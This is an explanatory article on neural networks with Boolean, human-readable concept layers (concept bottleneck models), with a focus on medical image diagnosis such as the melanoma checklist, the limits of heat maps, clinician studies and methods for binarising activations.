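# Neural networks that decide through Boolean, human-readable concepts

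## What a Boolean concept layer is

A Boolean concept layer is a layer inside a neural network whose outputs are yes-or-no statements in human vocabulary, such as "irregular streaks are present". The rest of the network can use only these outputs. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are tuned on examples during training. In most networks, people can't interpret the values computed between input and output. A Boolean concept layer makes one set of those values readable, but heavily restricts what they can be. Researchers mainly have medical image diagnosis in mind, because doctors must be able to check the grounds for a diagnosis.

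### One image, two models

Take a magnified photograph of a mole, 224 pixels by 224. With three colour values per pixel it is a list $x$ of 150,528 numbers. An ordinary classifier passes this list through a stack of layers and returns one figure, say a probability of 0.83 that the mole is a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. Each consists of units, and the number that a unit puts out for a given image is its activation. Huynh, in *Improving Rule Extraction from Neural Networks by Modifying Hidden Layer Representation*, writes the activation of unit $j$ in a small network as

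$$a_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}x_i\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

a weighted sum of the inputs that the function $\sigma$ squeezes into the range between 0 and 1. The last hidden layer of the mole classifier might hold 512 such activations, starting 0.03, 0.71, 0.44. Each of them typically blends texture, colour and position in a way that has no name.

Now replace that layer with one of three units. They stand for an atypical pigment network (an irregular mesh of brown lines), irregular streaks, and a blue-white veil. For the same photograph the units compute 0.91, 0.72 and 0.08. A cut at 0.5 turns these into 1, 1, 0. The last step of the model receives those three digits and nothing else, and applies a rule: melanoma if at least two of the three are present. (The rule is a toy, not a clinical one.)

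A concept, then, is a property of an input that people have a name for, and a concept predicate is a function of the input that returns 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not. The concept predictor $g$ maps the image to concept values, and the label predictor $f$ maps those values to the answer:

$$\hat c = g(x) \in \{0,1\}^K, \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c) = f(g(x)).$$

Hats mark the model's predictions. Without hats, $c$ and $y$ are the true values, which in practice are the annotators' labels. The notation $f(g(x))$ follows *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which gave this family of models its name. The paper also distinguishes task accuracy, which measures how well $\hat y$ predicts $y$, from concept accuracy, which measures how well $\hat c$ predicts $c$.

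With $K=3$ there are only eight possible patterns of concepts, so $f$ is a table of eight rows that a dermatologist could read quickly. As $K$ grows, the table soon becomes too long to read. The bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used come with 112 yes-or-no attributes, which allow about $5\times10^{33}$ patterns, so people can follow $f$ only if it has a simple form. They chose a single linear layer, which gives each attribute a weight for each species.

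Because $f$ receives only the concepts, the image can affect the diagnosis only through them. If a network instead predicts the three findings and the diagnosis side by side from a shared hidden layer, it displays the same list of findings, but as Koh and colleagues point out, editing a finding does not change the diagnosis. If $f$ receives both the findings and the image, an edit has some effect on the diagnosis, but the image also affects it directly.

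### Three constraints

The layer in the mole example meets three separate constraints:

- Its values are Boolean: each unit passes on exactly 0 or 1.
- Its units are concept-like: each responds to one recurring property of the image, not to a jumble of unrelated ones.
- Its units match human categories: each agrees with a category that people already name and can mark on an image.

A unit can meet any one of these and fail the other two. For example, four photographs could differ in whether the mole has irregular streaks and whether body hair crosses it.

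| Unit | Streaks and hair | Streaks, no hair | Hair, no streaks | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Q | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| R | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Unit P is only Boolean. It returns 1 when streaks and hair are both present or both absent, which nobody would call a property of a mole. Unit Q is concept-like because it measures the grain of the same fine skin texture in every photograph, but the grain comes in degrees and dermatologists have no word for it. Unit R matches the dermatologists' marks for streaks on all four photographs, but it does so by adding up ink marks, redness and body site, which happened to accompany streaks in this small set. A unit that matched the dermatologists on every possible image would compute the concept, so a unit like R can exist only because the data set is finite, as every real data set is.

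Huynh added a training penalty that pushes the activation patterns of different inputs apart, which moved the activations towards 0 and 1. This cut the number of rules needed to describe the network by 18% to 53% on four data sets. The units became closer to Boolean but no easier to name, because the penalty doesn't depend on what they mean.

In *Describing Objects by their Attributes*, Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009) also built Boolean features that they knew had no names. They had a list of 64 nameable attributes, such as "has wheel" and "furry", and found that a cat and a dog could match on all 64. So they learned tens of thousands of random splits, such as one that separates cats from dogs by texture, and kept 1,000 that a classifier could predict well. These features improved recognition, but they would be useless to a doctor who wants to know what the model found. Parikh and Grauman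 (2011) therefore made "nameability" a separate requirement. Their method looks for splits that improve classification and then predicts which of them a person could name.

Non-Boolean human categories are also common. To grade arthritis in knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues used ten properties that radiologists assess, such as narrowing of the joint space. All ten are ordinal, meaning they come in grades. A grade can be converted into several yes-or-no statements. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu and colleagues, 2021) describes this step for the bird data, where "wing color" becomes "has_wing_color_red", "has_wing_color_brown" and so on.

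Uncertain labels are harder to convert to Boolean values than graded ones. In CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, each of 14 observations is labeled positive, negative or uncertain. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) sets both negative and uncertain labels to 0, then uses "No Finding" as the answer to predict and the other 13 observations as concepts. A 0 in that model's training data therefore means that the observation was either absent or uncertain, but a reader would take it to mean absent.

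### Hard and soft concepts

A model has hard concepts if $f$ receives exactly 0 or 1 for each concept, and soft concepts if $f$ receives more information than that. For the mole, the hard version is (1, 1, 0). A soft version is either the probabilities (0.91, 0.72, 0.08) or the logits (2.31, 0.94, −2.44), which are the raw scores that $\sigma$ turns into those probabilities.

Many models that present themselves in terms of yes-or-no concepts are soft underneath. The bird attributes of Koh and colleagues are binary, but in two of their three training schemes $f$ takes the logits. In the remaining scheme $f$ learns from the true 0s and 1s, and at test time it still takes whatever $g$ puts out. Vectors are softer still. The University of Cambridge's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a lecture course, describes concept embedding models, which learn two vectors for each concept, one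 for "on" and one for "off", and pass on the mixture

$$\hat c_i = \hat p_i\,c_i^{+} + (1-\hat p_i)\,c_i^{-},$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the predicted probability that concept $i$ is present. The screen may show "streaks: yes" in all of these cases. Only with hard concepts is that word the whole of what $f$ received about streaks.

### Explanations inside the computation and after it

In a self-explaining model, the explanation is part of the computation that produces the answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists other names for the same idea, including "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design". The alternative, usually called a post-hoc explanation, comes from running a second procedure on a finished model. For the ordinary mole classifier, that explanation might be a heat map of the pixels that moved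 the score towards 0.83.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* that the output of the second procedure may not be faithful to what the model did and may be too coarse to account for the decision. The Cambridge lectures add that post-hoc methods often disagree about the same model, so at least some of them must be misleading.

Researchers can also look for named concepts inside an ordinary network. Koh and colleagues tried this on a standard bird classifier by training linear probes, which predict each attribute from a weighted sum of activations. The probes got 9.3% of attribute values wrong, compared with 3.1% to 3.4% for networks trained with a concept layer. A more sophisticated probe might have found more, but the concepts a person wants to ask about are not necessarily easy to read from an ordinary network.

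The term "self-explaining" applies to only part of a concept model. The statement "melanoma, because of an atypical network and irregular streaks" describes exactly what $f$ did, but it doesn't explain why $g$ returned 1 for streaks. Since $g$ is usually a deep network, its output is as hard to explain as an ordinary classifier's.

The term also covers looser designs than a fixed rule over Boolean values. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) defines a self-explaining model as one that combines terms $\theta_i(x)h_i(x)$, in the simplest case by adding them up. $h_i(x)$ is the degree to which concept $i$ is present, $\theta_i(x)$ is its weight, and the explanation is the list of these pairs. A neural network computes the weights from the image, and training makes them change slowly between similar images. The explanation therefore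 holds for one image and those similar to it, unlike the two-of-three rule for moles, which holds for every image.

### Intervention, completeness, leakage, grounding

Four more terms recur in arguments over whether these models work.

Intervention means replacing a predicted concept value with the correct one and recomputing the answer. If a dermatologist sees that the "streaks" are hairs, she sets the second digit to 0, the pattern becomes (1, 0, 0), and the toy rule no longer returns melanoma. This changes only the model's value, not the patient. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might help predict arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can improve the predicted grade even if treating the swelling would do nothing for the joint.

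Completeness is how fully the true concept values determine the label. Farhadi and colleagues measured something close to this by giving a classifier each object's true attributes rather than predicted ones, and it told their twenty classes apart with only 74% accuracy. Part of that shortfall may be due to the classifier, a naive Bayes model that treats attributes as independent within a class, but no classifier can distinguish a cat from a dog when their attribute lists are identical.

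Leakage is information about the label that passes through the concept layer although the true concept values do not contain it.

A concept unit is grounded if it responds to the part of the image that shows the concept. (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use "grounding" differently, to mean that a concept has an immediate meaning to people.) Farhadi and colleagues explain that if every wheel in the training photographs is on a car, bus, train or motorbike, a "wheel" classifier can learn to detect metal, and it will then miss the wheels of a wooden carriage. The true labels for "wheel" and "metallic" had a correlation of 0.71 in their training set and 0.17 in a second set, collected to weaken such correlations. On the second set, the predictions of classifiers trained in the usual way still had a correlation of 0.56. This fell to 0.28 when the researchers chose features that separate cars with visible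 wheels from cars without them, and did the same within every other class.

High concept accuracy does not rule this out, because test images usually contain the same coincidences as the training images. Margeloiu and colleagues applied heat-map methods to concept bottleneck models and concluded that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Heat maps are post-hoc explanations, so this conclusion is subject to the weaknesses of such methods.

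### From rule extraction to concept bottlenecks

In the 1990s, researchers mostly trained a network first and then tried to extract logical rules from it. In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) reviewed the many existing methods and warned that networks might never realise their full potential without some capacity for explanation.

Towell and Shavlik's *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991) is the closest ancestor of the Boolean concept layer. They translated biologists' rules about DNA into a network, trained it, and extracted improved rules from it. In one of their examples, a unit has a threshold of 10.9, three incoming links of weight 6.1 from inputs A, C and F, and four weak links of weight 1.1. Any two of A, C and F sum to 12.2, which switches the unit on, but one of them with all four weak inputs reaches only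 10.5. The weak links therefore never change the result, and the unit computes "at least 2 of A, C and F". On test data, the extracted rules made no more errors than the network of about 3,000 links that they replaced.

The method assumed that training roughly preserves the meaning the biologists' rules gave each unit, and that every unit ends up close to 0 or 1. The first assumption is the match to human categories, and the second is the Boolean constraint. Towell and Shavlik found that both held in their networks, but said that networks with an arbitrary starting configuration violate them. Other methods did without readable units. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes TREPAN, which queries a network as a black box and fits a decision tree to its outputs.

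Around 2009, image recognition researchers arrived at named intermediate layers for a different reason. They wanted to recognise things for which they had few or no pictures. *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) describes 50 kinds of animal by 85 attributes, such as colour and shape. A system that had learned the attributes from some animals could then identify others from their descriptions alone. *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (Kumar, Berg and colleagues, 2009) compares two photographs of faces by the scores of 65 classifiers, each trained on a describable trait. It uses the raw scores, between −1 and 1, which makes it an early example of a soft concept layer. It also adds "simile" classifiers, which judge whether a mouth or nose resembles that of a particular reference person, to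 capture cues that nobody can put into words.

Neural networks that predicted answers directly from pixels soon became more accurate than these systems, and named layers remained in use mainly where training examples were scarce. In 2018 Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola made explanation part of the network's design again, using concepts that the network learned without labels. On handwritten digits, one of these concepts seemed to represent diagonal strokes, judging by the training images that activated it most.

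Koh and colleagues returned to named concepts in 2020 and credited the 2009 work on faces and animals as the earlier version of their idea. Their method works with almost any network. It resizes one layer to have one unit per concept and adds a training penalty for every unit that departs from its annotation. Towell and Shavlik had to assume what their units meant, whereas this penalty directly trains units to match their intended meanings. In a later update of their survey, Hou and colleagues put medicine's share of research papers on self-explaining models from 2018 to 2025 at nearly half.

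## Why medical image diagnosis asks for named findings

Doctors who read medical images look for named findings, and for some diseases they add the findings up by a published rule. A Boolean concept layer has the same structure, so its designers can take the concepts, and sometimes the label predictor, from rules that doctors have already tried out on patients.

### Diagnosis by checklist

The seven-point checklist for melanoma dates from 1998. A doctor examines a mole through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier that shows structures beneath the skin's surface, and notes which of seven findings are present. De Rosa, Russo and colleagues explain in *Seven Point Checklist* that the checklist's developers tested the findings on 342 lesions (117 melanomas and 225 atypical moles). For each finding they calculated an odds ratio, which is the odds of melanoma when the finding is present divided by the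 odds when it is absent. Findings with an odds ratio above 5 are "major" and count 2 points, and the rest are "minor" and count 1. A lesion that scores 3 or more is considered suspicious.

The made-up mole from the previous section had an atypical network and irregular streaks but no blue-white veil. If the other four findings are absent too, it scores 3:

| Finding | Weight | Present? | Points |
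|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Blue-white veil | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Atypical blood vessels | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Irregular streaks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Irregular dots or globules | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Irregular blotches | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Regression (scar-like white areas, blue specks) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 3 |

With the findings numbered in that order, the checklist is a label predictor that returns 1 when

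$$2(\hat c_1+\hat c_2+\hat c_3)+\hat c_4+\hat c_5+\hat c_6+\hat c_7 \ge 3$$

and 0 otherwise. Seven yes-or-no findings allow 128 patterns, but one sentence covers them all: a lesion is suspicious if it has at least two major findings, one major and one minor, or three minor ones.

De Rosa and colleagues report that the checklist flags 95% of melanomas (its sensitivity) and clears 75% of harmless moles (its specificity). For a revised version, which flags any lesion with even one of the seven findings, they report a sensitivity of 85% to 93% and a specificity of 45% to 48%. Lowering the threshold can't reduce sensitivity on the same readings, so the two sets of figures must come from different lesions or different readers. The checklist also suits beginners. When 16 doctors new to dermoscopy tried several methods on 20 lesions, the checklist gave them higher sensitivity even before they took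 a training course.

The seven findings do not always determine the diagnosis. De Rosa and colleagues show an early melanoma whose only finding is regression, so it scores 1. They advise doctors to remove any lesion with regression over more than half its surface, whatever its score. About 10% of melanomas have no clear signs of malignancy at the first examination, and doctors catch these by comparing photographs taken months apart. A rule based on the seven findings could not flag such a melanoma from its first photograph without also flagging every harmless mole with the same findings.

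Some findings are not in the image. The review *Melanoma Skin Cancer* gives a different seven-point checklist, for signs that can be checked without a dermatoscope. It has the same weights and threshold, but its criteria include itching and a change in size, which a concept predictor could not detect from a single photograph.

Radiologists have similar vocabularies. LI-RADS, the Liver Imaging Reporting and Data System, standardises the findings they report when they suspect liver cancer. One finding, "non-rim arterial phase hyperenhancement", means that shortly after contrast agent is injected, the lesion looks brighter than the surrounding liver, and not only around its rim. *From black-box prediction to transparent insight* (Li and Li, 2026) describes a post-hoc method that translates a trained network's activation patterns into LI-RADS features such as this one.

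### What a heat map leaves out

Most explanations that researchers offer doctors are pictures. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a systematic review, found 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer. Seventeen used image-based explanations, and only eight used words that dermatologists would use. The most common image-based technique was Grad-CAM, which uses the network's gradients to estimate which regions of the image contributed most to the score and colours them.

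Suppose a network classifies a lung nodule as malignant and the heat map highlights the nodule's edge. Ali, Iftikhar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification* that the map looks the same whether the edge has spikes radiating from it (spiculation), has rounded bulges (lobulation), is poorly defined or has an unusual texture. To check the network's reasons, a radiologist needs to know which of these properties to look for. Wang, Karaman and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Interpretability in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, treat location as only one of five elements of interpretability, alongside visual recognisability, physical attribution, model transparency and actionability.

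Heat maps are also unreliable at locating lesions. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Aktas, Durak and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of three methods on mammograms. The map's hottest point fell inside the lesion experts had marked 41% of the time with Grad-CAM, and 30% and 35% of the time with the other two. In an earlier experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, several popular methods produced similar maps even after the researchers had progressively replaced the network's learned weights with random ones. With the learned weights gone, the maps must have depended largely on edges and textures in the image.

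Aktas and colleagues call an explanation plausible if it matches what a doctor expects, and faithful if it matches what the model computed. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is the more worrying kind of failure, because a doctor can't tell it from a good one by looking. Researchers rarely test the quality of their explanations. Of 490 radiology studies of deep learning published between 2016 and early 2021, 179 included some form of explanation, and only one of those formally measured its quality.

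Still, heat maps can expose some errors. Wang and colleagues describe a research team that used them to discover that a chest X-ray model relied on the markers showing the left and right sides of the image. The highlighted location was enough to reveal the error, because nothing in the corner of an X-ray film could be a sign of disease. Location would help less with the models for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) that Aktas and colleagues mention. Those models relied on the chest drains that doctors insert to treat the condition, and a drain lies close to the lung.

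An explanation in words can also be unfaithful. Aktas and colleagues warn that a vision-language model's written reasons for a diagnosis may be a plausible story composed after the fact. A 2025 study of the digestive tract found that methods that search a trained network for named concepts can also mislead.

### The instrument in the picture

In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) trained a network to sort images from inside the digestive tract into "normal" and "abnormal", where abnormal images showed conditions such as polyps and ulcerative colitis. The network was right on 95.3% of its test images. The researchers then asked whether it used two concepts, "polyp" and "instrument". Polyps should affect the answer, but instruments should not, because they appear in both kinds of image.

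They used two methods:

- TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) starts from example images with and without the concept. A linear classifier separates the two groups by their activations, which gives a direction in the layer that stands for the concept. The TCAV score is the share of images of a class for which a step in that direction raises the score for that class.
- CRP (concept relevance propagation) treats single channels of the layer as concepts. For each channel it draws a heat map and calculates how much the channel contributed to the answer.

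For polyps, TCAV gave the expected result: a score of 1 for abnormal images and 0 for normal ones. For instruments the methods disagreed. CRP found that an instrument channel counted in favour of "normal", while TCAV found no significant effect. (The paper is inconsistent about where they disagree, naming the normal class in one passage and the abnormal class in another.)

To test this, the researchers cut instruments out of some images and pasted them into others that had none. Accuracy fell from 0.943 to 0.783 on abnormal images and rose slightly, from 0.949 to 0.967, on normal ones. Both changes fit a network that treats an instrument as evidence of health. Pasted tubes could also lower accuracy on abnormal images by hiding parts of polyps, but that wouldn't explain the rise on normal ones.

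Storås and colleagues trace the disagreement to how the methods define a concept. CRP analyzes one channel at a time, while TCAV uses a weighted combination of all 2,048 channels in the layer. TCAV can miss a concept that matters if the linear classifier estimates this combination badly, and CRP fails if no single channel represents the concept.

If a concept bottleneck model has no unit for instruments, an instrument in the image could not count directly towards "normal". It could still make the "polyp" unit less likely to switch on, and that error would be harder to notice because the unit is named after a real medical finding.

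### What regulators ask for

Regulators do not require named findings. The main American text is a set of principles that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote with its Canadian and British counterparts. *CDRH Issues Guiding Principles for Transparency of Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (Tazbaz, 2024) announced them on 13 June 2024.

The FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* currently defines transparency as the degree to which appropriate information about a device is clearly communicated to the relevant people. That information includes the device's intended use, development, performance "and, when available, logic". Logic means how the device reached a result, and explainability is the degree to which that logic can be explained in a way a person can understand. The document describes providing the logic as "valuable" when it is "available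 and easily understood". It also recommends disclosing confidence intervals, known biases and gaps in the data, which a manufacturer can do even for a network that nobody can interpret. The FDA offers these principles as nonbinding "considerations".

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers of AI-enabled devices should submit and how they should manage a device over its lifetime. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, so it was still a draft in October 2026. Explainability doesn't exempt a product from review. Aktas and colleagues note that US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation, but not software that analyses medical images.

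The European Union's AI Act goes further by classifying many medical AI systems as high-risk and requiring providers to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output. But Aktas and colleagues point out that the Act's right to an explanation of an individual decision does not cover medical devices. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 also postponed the high-risk obligations for AI in medical devices to August 2028.

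Since the law doesn't demand named findings, the case for them depends on whether they help doctors and patients. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects arguments on both sides, including the objection that clinicians don't need to know how a system reached each recommendation if they are satisfied that it is accurate and reliable. This objection is serious, since doctors can trust a treatment without knowing how it works. But a shortcut can inflate the accuracy figures. A model that detects chest drains instead of the condition itself will do well in any test where treated patients have drains, but fail on the untreated patients who need the diagnosis most. Testing at other hospitals may not reveal this if doctors there treat the condition in the same way.

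### Studies with clinicians

The best evidence that named findings help comes from dermatology. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) reported in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* that explanations in dermatologists' own terms raised doctors' trust and confidence. This doesn't mean that the doctors made better diagnoses, since a doctor can also become more confident in a wrong answer.

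In a 2025 study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, half melanomas and half harmless moles, while a device tracked their eye movements. Their balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 2.8 percentage points higher with an AI system that gave detailed dermatological explanations than with a standard system that gave none. The difference was statistically significant but small, equivalent to slightly less than one extra correct answer for every two dermatologists across the 16 images. The doctors' eyes also fixed on more points when they disagreed with the AI, which the researchers took as a sign of greater mental effort. That effort could be a drawback in a busy clinic, or it could mean that doctors were checking the image properly.

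Storås and colleagues sent five experienced gastroenterologists, all familiar with machine learning, a questionnaire that asked for opinions instead of diagnoses and showed examples of each type of explanation. Besides Grad-CAM, CRP and TCAV, the explanations included prototype displays, which group the network's predictions and show a typical image for each group.

| Explanation | Positive | Mixed | Negative |
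|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM heat maps | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| CRP heat maps, one per concept | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Prototype displays | 4 | 0 | 1 |

One of the four positive verdicts on prototype displays was for model development only. The concept heat maps, which contain the "what" that ordinary heat maps lack, did worst. Several doctors found them too complex to use during a procedure, and most wanted a single, simple explanation. One doctor thought ordinary heat maps were better for detecting a finding and concept heat maps were better for characterising it. Another wanted no explanations during procedures and thought them more useful to scientists. Storås and colleagues concluded that the methods were not ready for the clinic but could help developers find faults.

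Five people are too few to establish what doctors want. Their complaints were also partly about presentation, and a stack of coloured maps looks very different from a line of text such as "atypical network, irregular streaks". Still, the study is evidence against the assumption that doctors will welcome any explanation that uses medical concepts.

Explanations in general have had mixed effects on clinicians' trust. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues in which clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations raised trust, while explanations that were confusing or poorly matched to the task had no effect or lowered it. The paper also cites a study by Wysocki and colleagues in which explanations helped less experienced staff and made ambiguous cases easier to understand, but took extra effort and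 risked encouraging over-reliance.

More trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable. Aktas and colleagues warn that a persuasive explanation can strengthen automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine despite evidence against it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, adds that doctors can do harm by ignoring good advice. One of the gastroenterologists said a doctor may lose faith in a correct model if its map highlights something other than what the doctor would look at. To find out whether named findings reduce these errors, researchers would have to count how often doctors accept wrong answers and reject right ones, with and without the findings on the screen, because questionnaires about trust don't measure this.

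### Graded and disputed findings

A Boolean concept layer needs a correct yes or no for every finding, but experts often disagree about which findings are present. In *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers*, Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues (2022) had five observers judge 200 images. They note that critics consider dermoscopy subjective, and that in most earlier studies of agreement each observer judged fewer than 50 cases.

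Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two people agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose that two dermatologists each see streaks in 20% of moles. By chance alone they would both say yes in 4% of cases and both say no in 64%, so $p_e$ is 0.68. If they actually agree on 84% of moles, kappa is only 0.16/0.32, or 0.5.

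*Exploring Small-Diameter Melanomas* compares dermatologists with a benchmark colleague who had more than 20 years of experience. For atypical pigment network, agreement with the benchmark (kappa) was between 0.41 and 0.60 for four dermatologists, between 0.21 and 0.40 for one, and 0.20 or below for another. For atypical streaks, it was between 0.41 and 0.60 for two and between 0.21 and 0.40 for two. *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* also found variable and sometimes low agreement between experts, with the lowest for dots and globules and the highest for network structures and vessels.

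Experts can agree more closely. In *Dermoscopy of Melanomas on the Trunk and Extremities in Asians*, two observers reached kappas from 0.554 to 0.804 on twelve features, including the blue-white veil, atypical network and irregular streaks. Two people working on the same study may settle on shared definitions more easily than a larger group does.

These disagreements can change a diagnosis. The made-up mole scores exactly 3, so a dermatologist will call it suspicious only if they see streaks. If a single dermatologist labels the training images, the "streaks" unit learns how that person uses the term, and other doctors will sometimes disagree with its output.

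Other findings come in degrees. In the lung scans that Ali and colleagues used, radiologists had rated eight properties of each nodule. Six, including spiculation and lobulation, are grades on a scale, and the other two are categories. Splitting a grade into yes-or-no statements, such as "at least 3", does not address disagreement among radiologists. If three radiologists grade a nodule's spiculation at 2, 3 and 4, a majority vote on "at least 3" gives "yes", and the label does not record that one radiologist disagreed. Ali and colleagues avoided this by training on each radiologist's ratings instead of a single averaged label.

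Radiologists also graded the diagnosis itself, rating how likely each nodule was to be malignant. To get a yes-or-no task, the researchers left out nodules with intermediate average ratings, which they acknowledge excludes the ambiguous cases that doctors meet in practice. Because ratings of the eight properties may be noisy or insufficient for diagnosis, the classifier also receives unnamed image features. The researchers therefore caution that the named properties do not completely explain its answers.

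## How activations are made zero or one

Disputed labels make it hard to decide what a Boolean concept layer should output. Even with perfect labels, the usual training method doesn't work on units that return exactly 0 or 1, because it needs outputs that change gradually. Some researchers round the outputs only after training, while others build the rounding into training.

### Why a step function blocks training

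Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. To do this, it needs the gradient for every weight: the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Backpropagation computes these gradients by working backwards from the loss, layer by layer. Suppose a "streaks" unit computes a logit $a$ from its inputs and passes on

$$h = H(a) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

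The gradient for a weight $w$ that feeds this unit is a product of three terms:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\cdot H'(a)\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial w}.$$

The step function $H$ is flat on both sides of zero, so the middle term and the product are both 0. In the mole example, the logit for streaks was 0.94. At 0.93 or 0.95 the unit would still pass on 1, and the loss would be the same. Even if the "streaks" are really hairs, the gradient is 0 and doesn't lower the logit. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, recall that this problem led researchers to replace the hard-threshold units of early networks with sigmoids.

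The step function blocks only the gradient that comes back from the diagnosis. If annotators have labelled the findings, the concept predictor can learn from those labels through the smooth function $\sigma(a)$, and the label predictor can learn from the true 0s and 1s, so training doesn't have to differentiate the step. Training needs other methods when errors in the diagnosis should also change the concept units, or when there are no concept labels.

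### Thresholding after training

The simplest method is to train with smooth activations and convert them to zero or one afterwards, usually with a threshold at a probability of 0.5. The label predictor may then receive values unlike those it was trained on. In *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a standard image classifier on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. When they converted the last hidden layer's activations to zero or one at a median threshold, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 90.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.2% to 70.7% on CIFAR-100.

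The right threshold is not always obvious. Bengio and colleagues wanted each unit to switch on for 10% of inputs, but a threshold of 0.5 gave the wrong proportion, so they tuned it to produce 10%. A single threshold makes even less sense when units have no natural scale. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) builds a concept layer from unlabelled features whose typical strengths vary widely. It divides each feature by a preset high or low percentile of that feature's own activations and caps the result, but keeps it as a graded value rather than zero or one.

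A threshold also discards the model's uncertainty, and the losses can add up. Suppose a rule flags a lesion if at least one of three findings is present, much as the revised seven-point checklist does with seven. For one lesion the model gives each finding a probability of 0.4, and the findings are independent. The probability that at least one is present is

$$1-(1-0.4)^3 = 1-0.216 = 0.784.$$

A threshold of 0.5 sets all three findings to absent, so the rule does not flag the lesion. "Absent" is the best guess for each finding alone, but the chance that all three are absent is only 21.6%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would flag this lesion, but it would also flag a lesion with one finding at 0.31 and the others at 0, which has only a 31% chance of meeting the rule.

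### A penalty for undecided units

If every activation already lies close to one end of its range, rounding changes little. González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017), in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, retrained finished networks to bring this about. Their units use the hyperbolic tangent, so activations run from −1 to 1 and the natural cut is at 0. For each unit, they take the mean size of its activation over all inputs, ignoring the sign:

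$$\hat\rho=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}|a_i|.$$

They then compare $\hat\rho$ with a target $\rho = 0.99$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\hat\rho)=\rho\ln\frac{\rho}{\hat\rho}+(1-\rho)\ln\frac{1-\rho}{1-\hat\rho}.$$

Take a unit whose activations on four inputs are 0.9, −0.8, 0.2 and −0.1. Their mean size is 0.5, so the penalty is

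$$0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.5}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.5}=0.676-0.039=0.637.$$

If retraining moves the activations to 0.95, −0.95, 0.85 and −0.85, the mean size rises to 0.9 and the penalty falls to 0.071. The penalty is zero when the mean size is 0.99. Because the formula ignores signs, a unit can be near 1 for some inputs and near −1 for others. A unit stuck at 0.99 for every input also has zero penalty, although a reader can't learn anything about the input from its output.

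The extreme target is essential. No activation is larger than 1 in size, so a mean of 0.99 leaves at most 2% of inputs with an activation between −0.5 and 0.5. Bengio and colleagues used a penalty of the same form to keep sigmoid units at an average of 0.1, but the units tended to stay near 0.1 for every input instead of switching fully on for a tenth of them. They added random noise to the units' inputs to discourage this, because a noisy unit gives a reliable output only if its input is strongly positive or strongly negative.

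González and colleagues add the penalty to the loss with a weight $\beta$, which starts at 0 and rises in steps of 0.1. If accuracy falls, they go back to the last saved version. They combine this polarisation with pruning, which removes connections one at a time. After each removal, they retrain the network and restore the connection if accuracy stays more than one percentage point below its original level.

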